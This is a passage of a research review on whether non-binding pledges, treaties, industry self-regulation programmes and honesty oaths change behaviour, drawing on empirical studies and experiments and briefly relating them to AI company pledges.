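States that already intend to comply are more likely to join an agreement, which would normally make it look more effective than it is. Yet some researchers found that ratifying a human rights treaty was associated with worse behaviour. These treaties are binding, but the UN committees that oversee them cannot impose penalties, and other governments have little reason to act when a state mistreats its own citizens.

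Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty usually had better ratings than those that had not, but compliance was far from universal. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, as had 47% of those with an estimated 64,000 to 128,000 acts of genocide. In a shorter summary of the research, Hathaway wrote that the torture practices of countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture were, on average, nearly impossible to distinguish from those of countries that had not.

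Hathaway tested whether countries that had ratified a treaty did better or worse than predicted by factors such as wealth, war, population, democracy and the country's rating in the previous year. The most common result was no detectable difference. No treaty was reliably associated with better practice, and several were associated with worse practice. Some of the negative results depended on the method used. The Genocide Convention's appeared only when the analysis allowed for permanent differences between countries, and the Torture Convention's only when it didn't.

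Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that ratified had better ratings than expected for genocide, women's seats in parliament and, under one agreement, civil liberties. But their torture ratings were worse than expected, and most of the good results disappeared when Hathaway included less complete democracies.

Hathaway explains the negative results by arguing that ratifying expresses a position. If other governments and campaigners reward a government for taking that position without checking its conduct, it can ratify to relieve pressure for more difficult changes. Hathaway could not rule out another explanation, that governments with worse records are keener to ratify. The study is therefore good evidence that ratification alone rarely brings a large improvement, but weak evidence that it makes governments more repressive.

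Its figures also support the signalling account. Under Article 21 of the Torture Convention, a state can agree to let other states file complaints against it. Among countries that were at least moderately democratic, those with the worst torture ratings had ratified the Convention about as often as those with the best. They had almost never accepted Article 21:

| Moderate and full democracies | Ratified the Convention | Accepted complaints under Article 21 |
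| --- | --- | --- |
| Least torture | 49% | 42% |
| Most torture | 51% | 2% |

The possibility of complaints seems to have deterred the worst offenders from joining. It did not clearly reduce torture in the countries that accepted Article 21, whose torture ratings were no better than Hathaway's other factors would predict.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached similar conclusions from data on 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They rated each government's use of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale and counted how many of six UN treaties the state had ratified. In their main analysis, each additional treaty ratified was associated with more repression. The estimate was −0.069, in the statistical model's units rather than points on the scale, and was unlikely to be due to chance.

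They then allowed for the year, and the estimate fell to −0.034, too small to distinguish from zero. This correction is important because ratifications and reported repression both rose around the world during the period, so the two could go together without either causing the other. Some critics suspected that ratifying attracts closer scrutiny, which uncovers more abuse. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked 15 randomly chosen states and found no systematic increase in how much the US State Department wrote about torture after a country ratified the Convention.

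### Domestic groups and courts

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called their article's subject a "paradox of empty promises" because they also found that the more international non-governmental organisations a country's citizens belonged to, the less its government repressed them. This held in every version of the analysis. They argue that governments ratify treaties insincerely, but the treaties make human rights harder to dismiss, and campaigners then use them to embarrass governments. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a less repressive government also makes it easier for citizens to join such organisations.

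Simmons studied this route more closely in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). A treaty can put a subject on a government's agenda, give people grounds to sue, and encourage them to organise because they now have a recognised claim. Each of these effects depends on citizens having both a reason to act and some chance of success. In a stable democracy most rights are already secure, so a treaty adds little. In a harsh dictatorship, courts obey the government and organising is dangerous. Simmons therefore expected the largest effects in countries between the two, especially those moving towards democracy, and found them there for several rights, including protection from torture.

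This helps to explain Hathaway's results. An average over 166 countries combines places where a treaty could help with many where it could not, so a real effect in the first group may not show up. Simmons tried to correct for selection by using factors that influence ratification but should not affect rights directly, such as a country's legal tradition and how many of its neighbours had ratified. Neighbours' ratification is an imperfect choice because democratisation across a region can both increase ratifications and reduce torture.

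In one case study, lawyers in Colombia used the UN convention on discrimination against women, along with other treaties, to challenge a total ban on abortion. In 2006 the Constitutional Court allowed abortion in some circumstances. Colombia faced no penalty under the convention, but a domestic court could change the law once somebody brought a case. A non-binding declaration would carry less weight in such a court, though judges have cited Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration.

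Campaigners can also use a non-binding text without going to court. In 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration by 35 states that included a commitment to respect human rights. The Soviet government mainly wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. In 1976 dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor Soviet compliance, and the following year the Charter 77 movement in Czechoslovakia cited the Final Act. Daniel Thomas credits these groups with turning an empty promise into political change, an argument Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite as close to their own.

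The Soviet authorities arrested the Moscow group's founder, Yuri Orlov, in 1977 and later sent him to a labour camp. Communist rule in Europe ended more than a decade later, for many reasons besides the Final Act. But it clearly changed what the dissidents did, and they could use the Final Act because their governments had signed and published it.

### Treaties in general and the Sustainable Development Goals

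Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Among treaties on other subjects, including the environment and human rights, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. But successful treaties tended to work through socialisation rather than slow legal processes. Enforcement may matter partly because it persuades governments early on that others will comply.

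The largest review of a non-binding declaration concerns the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals with 169 targets that all UN members adopted in 2015. The goals are as broad as the Rio Declaration but have measurable targets and a procedure for governments to report voluntarily on their progress. In *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues assessed more than 3,000 studies published since 2016. They found that the goals had mainly influenced how governments, companies and others talk about sustainable development, and that governments had seldom passed new laws or moved money because of them.

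A change in language can matter, as the Helsinki groups showed. Many of the studies covered only the first few years of the goals, though by then a third of the time for meeting them had passed. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2025*, from the United Nations, found that 35% of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, while 18% were further from being met than in 2015. These figures measure compliance rather than the effect of the goals. The pandemic set back targets that governments might otherwise have met, and some of the progress, such as the spread of electricity and internet access, had begun before 2015.

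## Studies of companies that joined voluntary programmes

Companies have been joining voluntary programmes on pollution, labour standards and climate change since the 1980s. Some closely resemble the AI pledges, in that competitors made a public promise together, often after a scandal or under threat of regulation, and then reported on their own progress. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers can compare members and non-members of some programmes using figures collected independently of those programmes.

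### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls in the United States suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless company could damage the reputation of all the others. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

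The practices specified procedures rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

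King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical companies, which owned 3,606 plants, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme at any time. The researchers weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of that size making similar products. Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. Once the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap in improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so neither analysis found any benefit from membership.

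The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss some of the programme's benefit.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It corrected for selection much as Simmons did for human rights treaties, using factors that affect joining but not the outcome. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from New Jersey regulators might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but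 that pressure would not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of cuts. The estimate would be wrong if Dow learned a cleaner technique in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana. But that would probably make the programme look better than it was, so it does not explain the increase.

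One possible explanation for the increase in pollution, according to King and Lenox, is that membership can act as a "smoke screen". Before the programme, campaigners and regulators could tell companies apart by how each responded to criticism. Afterwards the members all looked alike, and a dirty company could answer complaints by pointing to its membership. Under less pressure, it could spend less on reducing pollution.

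### Accidents and outside certification

The programme seems to have done much better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they still estimated a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate depends on the questionable assumption that pressure from regulators over pollution makes companies join but does not itself make plants safer.

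The difference between accidents and pollution may come from who bears the harm. An explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts public attention, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people, and outsiders rarely notice a slight increase. A company that already wants fewer accidents can use a trade association's advice on preventing them, even if nobody checks that it does.

The association redesigned Responsible Care in 2002. According to Quality Digest, members had to obtain outside certification of their headquarters and plants and publish performance data. Certification became mandatory in 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King wrote that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

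Later studies found little sign that certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. These results do not rule out a small benefit.

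The auditors certified that a company had the right management system, not that its emissions were low. A plant with high emissions could pass if it had the right procedures, so certification did little to raise the chance of others noticing those emissions. The auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire in September 2026 will also assess internal controls.

### Two programmes with better results

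The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, make someone responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. Outside auditors usually check that it has done so. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, report that setting up such a system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. The audits may also uncover violations of the law, which makes certification riskier for a facility that has committed them.

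Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified facilities in a sample of about 3,700 regulated under the US Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities spent less time in violation of the law than they would have without joining, even after accounting for each facility's earlier record and for the fact that facilities chose whether to join. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of over 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

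Both ISO 14001 and Responsible Care certify management systems, so it is unclear why ISO 14001 worked when certification under Responsible Care apparently did not. Pressure from customers may be part of the reason, since some, such as Ford, required their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. Facilities also chose to seek ISO certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on companies that had joined under easier terms. A manager who volunteers for an expensive audit may already intend to cut pollution, and researchers can only partly correct for that. Studies elsewhere have produced conflicting results on ISO 14001, and one found that neither it nor a similar European scheme improved the regulatory performance of British facilities.

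The nuclear industry's programme had stronger backing. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to assess how safely they ran their plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who concluded in a book that the Institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. On two occasions the Institute showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator. The Commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

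The Institute could report companies to the Commission, which had the power to close them, so it did not need to punish them itself. Rees called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Institute also had few companies to watch, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less. But the evidence comes from a case study with no comparison group, and the government also tightened its own safety rules after Three Mile Island. The Institute probably helped, but we don't know how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

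### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry created the Climate Challenge to reduce greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. The Clinton administration was considering tradable emissions permits, and the industry hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary. Each company that joined chose its own commitments, reported on them every year and could leave without penalty. The Department reviewed the reports but did not punish companies that fell short.

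Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 electricity companies that together produced 61% of the country's electricity. Sixty-two joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The researchers first estimated what made a company likely to join early, late or not at all. They then used those estimates to compare carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, allowing for other factors such as fossil fuel use.

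Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners reduced their emissions significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners and participants as a group did not. The estimated relative reduction was 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants together.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The paper's example is an early joiner whose emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour between 1996 and 2000. This is a 70% fall, and the 14.1% appears to be that figure divided by five years. A typical electricity company could hardly have cut its emissions so much in that time, so the model probably exaggerates the difference between early joiners and the rest.

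Early joiners were under more pressure than the others. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, they were among the largest sellers in their states, and more of them belonged to the trade association that helped create the programme. They had also already spent more on controlling air pollution. The Department had suggested that participants might receive credit for their reductions if permits became compulsory, which gave companies already cutting emissions a reason to put those cuts on record.

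Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even companies that never joined. By the time they joined, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the Department announced that participants had promised cuts equivalent to more than 44 million metric tons of carbon. A company joining after that could expect the programme to look successful whatever it did.

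This fits the idea that early signatories sign for their own reasons and later ones sign because others have. Much of the early joiners' advantage could therefore be due to selection, although the researchers tried to correct for it. Early signatories of the AI pledges also score higher than later ones, and much of that difference could be due to selection too.

### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact is more like the Earth Charter than an industry programme. Since 2000 it has asked companies to support nine broad principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and in 2004 it added a tenth, on corruption. The principles draw partly on the Rio Declaration. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive and must then publish an annual progress report, which nobody verifies. The Compact's founders expected companies to improve by learning from each other.

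Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this on 2,950 American companies between 2000 and 2010, of which only 42 were members. "Bluewashing" is the critics' term for using the UN's blue flag to improve a company's image. Their data came from a ratings firm that counted each company's "strengths" and "concerns". A company could earn a strength by starting a recycling scheme, even an ineffective one. Concerns included hazardous waste and major labour controversies, which are more expensive to put right. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns, but not the strengths, matched actual pollution levels.

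Joining was associated with about 1.1 extra strengths and 0.5 extra concerns, relative to the change among non-members over the same years. The pattern held when Berliner and Prakash matched each member with five companies of similar size and profitability. Members seem to have made inexpensive changes while avoiding those that cost more.

The finding that members did not improve is more certain than the finding that membership made their conduct worse. Companies with more concerns were more likely to join in the first place, and a company that saw a scandal coming might have joined to protect itself. Members might also attract more scrutiny, though Berliner and Prakash found no sign of this for concerns.

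Berliner and Prakash took their results as support for monitoring, and cited an early draft of Vidovic and colleagues' study of Responsible Care certification. The draft found that members polluted less after certification began. The published article found no such effect, so the case for outside certification is weaker than it looked at the time.

The Compact does expel companies, but only for failing to report. For most of the period, a member could go four years without submitting anything before it was expelled. By 2011 the Compact had excluded more than 2,000 companies, according to Common Dreams (2011), but UN inspectors found that it lacked an effective monitoring system. A company that polluted heavily could remain a member if it filed its reports on time. The threat of expulsion therefore encouraged companies to write reports, and the Compact's record provides little evidence about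 what would happen if it expelled companies for their conduct.

### Chief executives, fund managers and banks

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement promising to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The chief executives of 181 companies signed it. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, compared the signatories with other companies in the same industries. Signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often and paid more in penalties. These findings mostly concern conduct before signing, so they are evidence about which companies sign such statements rather than about the effect of signing.

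Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon followed American mutual funds before and after their managers signed the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported pledge to consider environmental and social issues when investing. Funds whose managers signed attracted more money than similar funds. However, the environmental and social ratings of the companies they invested in did not improve on average, so investors apparently responded to the signature without checking what the funds held.

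Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied banks' climate pledges in *Business as Usual* (2024), using detailed loan records from 19 European countries. The banks that made pledges were typically large and already lent heavily to polluting industries. They reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without pledges reduced theirs by a similar amount. The estimates were precise enough to rule out anything more than a small extra cut by the banks with pledges. The pledges raised the banks' environmental ratings, but the banks' borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets of their own.

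The largest group making such pledges was the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the UN helped to launch in April 2021. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets. By late 2024 the Alliance had more than 140 members, but Republican politicians in the United States were accusing it of boycotting fossil fuel companies and breaking competition law. The six largest American banks all left within about a month, starting with Goldman Sachs in December 2024.

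The remaining members voted in April 2025 to drop the requirement to align their lending with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Banks kept leaving, with HSBC going in July and Barclays and UBS in August. The Alliance then suspended its activities, and in October it announced that members had voted to close it. Its guidance remained available to banks.

Each departure probably made the next one easier, since a bank that leaves alone attracts more criticism than one that follows its competitors. The Alliance had no way to keep members once belonging to it became politically damaging, and it closed even after weakening the promise they made. The closure does not show that every bank abandoned its own targets, and many said they would keep them.

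### Missed targets that few people noticed

Many companies also set climate targets individually. In a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020. Of these, 88 (about 8%) reported missing their targets. Another 320 (31%) stopped mentioning theirs, so outsiders could not tell whether they had succeeded. The remaining 61% or so met their targets, but this is weak evidence that the targets changed what companies did, because companies choose their own.

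The press reported almost none of the failures. The researchers found no significant drop in the share prices or environmental ratings of companies that missed their targets, and press coverage of them did not significantly worsen. Yet the companies' coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets.

If a missed target has a 5% chance of being noticed, reputation alone would make a company keep its promise only if the loss from being noticed were at least 20 times the gain from missing the target. The 320 vanished targets suggest that companies can reduce that chance further by saying nothing. A duty to report the final result would make it harder for them to stay silent.

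### How design relates to results

*Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Justin Sides, combined earlier studies with data on more than 30,000 firms. It found no sign that participants improved more than non-participants overall, and programmes in which companies monitored themselves did particularly badly. The average hides differences between programmes, but it suggests that the disappointing results for Responsible Care and the Climate Challenge were typical.

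Precise targets help outsiders recognise a failure, but they do not guarantee that a programme has an effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that participating chemical companies cut their releases more than non-participants did. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later pointed out that the law was already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. With those two excluded, the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared. The Sofia Protocol's apparent success had a similar explanation.

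The threat of regulation seems to matter more, though companies have to believe that the government will regulate if they fail and won't if they succeed. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* examines agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France and finds that companies and regulators carry them out when regulators can commit credibly to their objectives. Credible commitment is harder where power is divided and many groups can influence policy. In 1995, for example, German industry promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% in return for a signal that the government would not impose an energy tax. A new government introduced one in 1999, although industry paid reduced rates.

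Industry associations are also poorly placed to punish their members. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties companies can agree to impose on one another, and that an association that depends on membership fees has little reason to expel anyone. They suggest leaving sanctions to "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission played that role for the nuclear industry.

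The table compares how the programmes were designed. It cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, because there are few programmes and the features tend to occur together. None of the studies tested the effect of expelling companies for poor performance.

| Programme | Precise duties | Outside audit | Expulsion | Buyer pressure | Threat of regulation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
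| Nuclear power institute | Safety standards for running plants | Industry body, with a regulator behind it | Little needed; the regulator could close a plant | Little | Strong | Much safer plants, according to a case study without a comparison group |
| ISO 14001 | Procedures, not emission levels | Usually | Loss of certificate | Yes, from some large customers | Existing law applied separately | Better legal compliance and lower emissions in two US studies; mixed results elsewhere |
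| 33/50 | Percentage cuts for 17 chemicals | No | No | Little | Moderate | Disputed; the law explains part of the cut |
| Responsible Care before certification | Procedures, not emission levels | No | Possible but unused | Little | Moderate | Fewer accidents; pollution no better or worse than at non-members |
| Responsible Care after certification | Procedures, not emission levels | Yes, of management systems | Possible | Some | Moderate | No detectable further effect on emissions or accidents |
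| Climate Challenge | Each company chose its own | No; government reviewed reports | No | Little | Strong for early joiners | Early joiners cut emissions more; late joiners did not |
| UN Global Compact | No | No | Only for not reporting | Little | Weak | More cheap improvements; no progress on costly problems |
| Principles for Responsible Investment | No | No | Mainly for not reporting | Investors rewarded signing | Weak | More money for signatories; no average improvement in what they held |
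| Bank climate pledges | Banks set their own targets | Limited | Rarely an issue, since banks could leave | Some, from investors | Weak, with political pressure against membership in the US | Lending changed no more than at other banks; main alliance closed |

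## Experiments on promises, oaths and codes of ethics

Companies choose whether to join voluntary programmes, so studies of them can never fully rule out selection. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who reads a code of ethics or takes an oath, which means the groups differ only by chance.

These experiments are less realistic as a result. The subjects are mostly students or online workers who decide alone and can gain a few dollars at most by breaking their word. Researchers also can't make anyone promise sincerely, so they usually randomise the opportunity to promise. *I'll Be There*, a field experiment, varied the wording of an invitation email so that some people were more likely to promise to attend. Promising seemed to increase attendance, but the estimate was imprecise.

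### The ACM code and software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

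The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each of 11 scenarios, everyone then chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most of the scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

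The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals with the code (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 without it (38%).

The sample was too small to show that the code has no effect. When answers split about evenly, a difference between the groups of 49 and 56 professionals has to reach about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant, and a difference between the student groups about 25. Both thresholds rise after correcting for the 11 scenarios tested. The professionals' answers to the Volkswagen scenario are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in cheating to a 24-point rise. The experiment therefore makes a large improvement unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of 10 points, which would matter to a company with thousands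 of developers.

A replication would need about 400 people in each group to detect a 10-point effect reliably in a single scenario, and nobody seems to have run one. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the result as part of its evidence that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, but a sample of 168 people is too small to establish that.

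The design also limits what the result means, because the experiment compared a detailed code with a general mention of ethical standards rather than no mention at all. Participants did not promise to follow the code, and they only reported what they would do.

McNamara and colleagues noticed that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. They suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than a code does. But they did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

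### Which oaths reduced cheating

*I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers quickly, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as a "tax" to the Red Cross. They could under-report their earnings without penalty.

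Participants who saw no oath reported an average of 82.3% of their income, and those who saw one reported 86.2%. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that ten of the 21 oaths increased the share of income reported, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The table gives the unadjusted averages for some of the oaths.

| Oath | Average share of income reported | Participants who under-reported |
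| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Basic: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Basic, but about "reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Basic, plus an acknowledgement that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Basic, plus an acknowledgement that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
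| Basic, introduced by "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Basic, but sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Basic, introduced as a way to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most effective oath named the exact act in which people might cheat, and it cut the tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Appeals to honour, character and trust did little. The experts who had helped to design the study forecast which oaths would work best, but their forecasts had almost no correlation with the results.

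The evidence that an oath helps is stronger than the evidence that a specific oath helps more than a vague one. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the other 20 oaths did significantly better than the basic one. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, contrasts specific wording with a sentence such as "I hereby accept the principles of ethical conduct". Many corporate codes read like that sentence, but none of the 21 oaths was as general, so the experiment did not test the contrast directly.

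People who took the oath just before reporting their income reported 87.4% of it, slightly more than the 85.0% reported by those who took it before the sorting task. That task lasted two minutes at most, whereas a company may face its hardest decision years after signing a pledge.

Two other facts suggest caution. An earlier series of studies in several countries, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, also found a small benefit overall, but the oath increased dishonesty in one of them. The tax game also offered very little temptation, since average income was 49 pence and a typical participant could gain only about 17 pence by reporting nothing.

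### Promises to another person

In the tax game, cheating hurt a charity. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied promises from one stranger to another. Player A could end the game at once, leaving each player with $5, or trust player B. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. Because A could get nothing either way, A could not tell from a payout of $0 whether B had cheated.

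A selfish B would take the $14 regardless of any earlier message. Yet when B could first send A a written message, the share of Bs who chose to roll rose from 44% to 67%. In a second version, where A's safe option paid each player $7, the share rose from 25% to 49%. Messages from A to B had no such effect.

Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of those who could have sent a promise but didn't. This gap could be due to selection, because each B chose whether to promise. But the overall rate of cooperation also rose, from 34% without messages to 57% with them, when both versions are combined. It would have stayed the same if promises had only shown which players were already trustworthy, so being able to promise changed what some people did.

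Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt. In their model, B feels worse about taking the $14 the more B thinks A was counting on a roll. B gives up $4 by rolling, so B rolls when:

sensitivity to guilt × how likely B thinks A considered a roll × $10 > $4

A player with a sensitivity of 0.6 would roll only if that likelihood were above about 0.67, and a promise can raise it above that level. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in expectations could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake. If guilt depends on what others expect, a pledge that everyone dismisses as public relations puts little pressure on the person who made it, but the pledge may still have some force if people value keeping their word in itself.

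Reputation does not seem to explain this. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind rerun, designed to remove any concern about what an outside observer might think. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. So people sometimes keep a costly promise even when nobody can catch them breaking it, which the reputation condition alone would not predict.

### Pledge and review

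A promise to one partner is simpler than a joint pledge, in which each party may wait for the others to act. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) modelled the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which countries choose their own targets and then review one another's progress. They put 195 German students into groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth €1 each, which they could keep or contribute to the group.

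If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the chance of that loss by 2 percentage points. A €1 chip above the threshold was therefore worth 40 cents to every member in reduced risk, plus a fixed return of 5 cents. The group gained €2.25 in total, but the contributor got back only 45 cents. Each member therefore had a financial reason to leave contributing to the others, even though the group did best if everyone contributed.

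Each group set a shared target, then each member pledged an amount and contributed in two rounds. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. Some groups also had a review, in which members graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient") and saw the average grades. The review took place after the pledges, between the rounds of contributions or at the end.

Reviews had a clearer effect on what groups promised than on what they gave. Groups that expected a review after the pledges or at the end set targets about 13 chips higher than groups without one, and pledges rose too. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when the review came at the end, which cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. But with only ten groups in each condition, a gap that large could easily be due to chance (P = 0.112). Reviews at the other two times also made no significant difference to contributions.

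In every version, members on average pledged less than the target required and contributed less than they pledged. Those who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot, so a high pledge was weak evidence of what a member would do. One or two members who held back early could also make a group fail, because the others then cut their own contributions.

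All the groups in the experiment, including those without a review, could see exactly what each member had pledged and given, so the review added only open approval or disapproval. The experiment did not test auditors who uncover hidden conduct, so it does not show that monitoring is useless.

### Why an oath might work when a code does not

The ACM experiment and the oath experiment do not strictly contradict each other, because the most effective oath reduced the share of people who cheated by about 13 percentage points, and the ACM experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size. There are also reasons to expect an oath to change behaviour more than a code does. People who took an oath had committed themselves, whereas the developers had only read someone else's rules. The most effective oath also named one act, which participants carried out within minutes. An organisation's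 code covers many possible acts, and employees may have read it years before they face any of them.

The Dutch banking sector provides a test outside the laboratory. Since 2015 every employee in the sector has had to swear an oath to, among other things, act with care and put customers' interests first. The oath is general, but employees who break it can face disciplinary proceedings. Even so, researchers found that two thirds of the staff who swore it did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

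Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to 201 bank branches. Each posed as a customer who wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car despite having €12,000 in savings. Using the savings would have been cheaper for the customer, but a loan would have earned the bank money. When the customer did not mention the bankers' oath, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan, compared with 29.9% when the customer began by asking what the oath was for. Asking how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath, did not have this effect.

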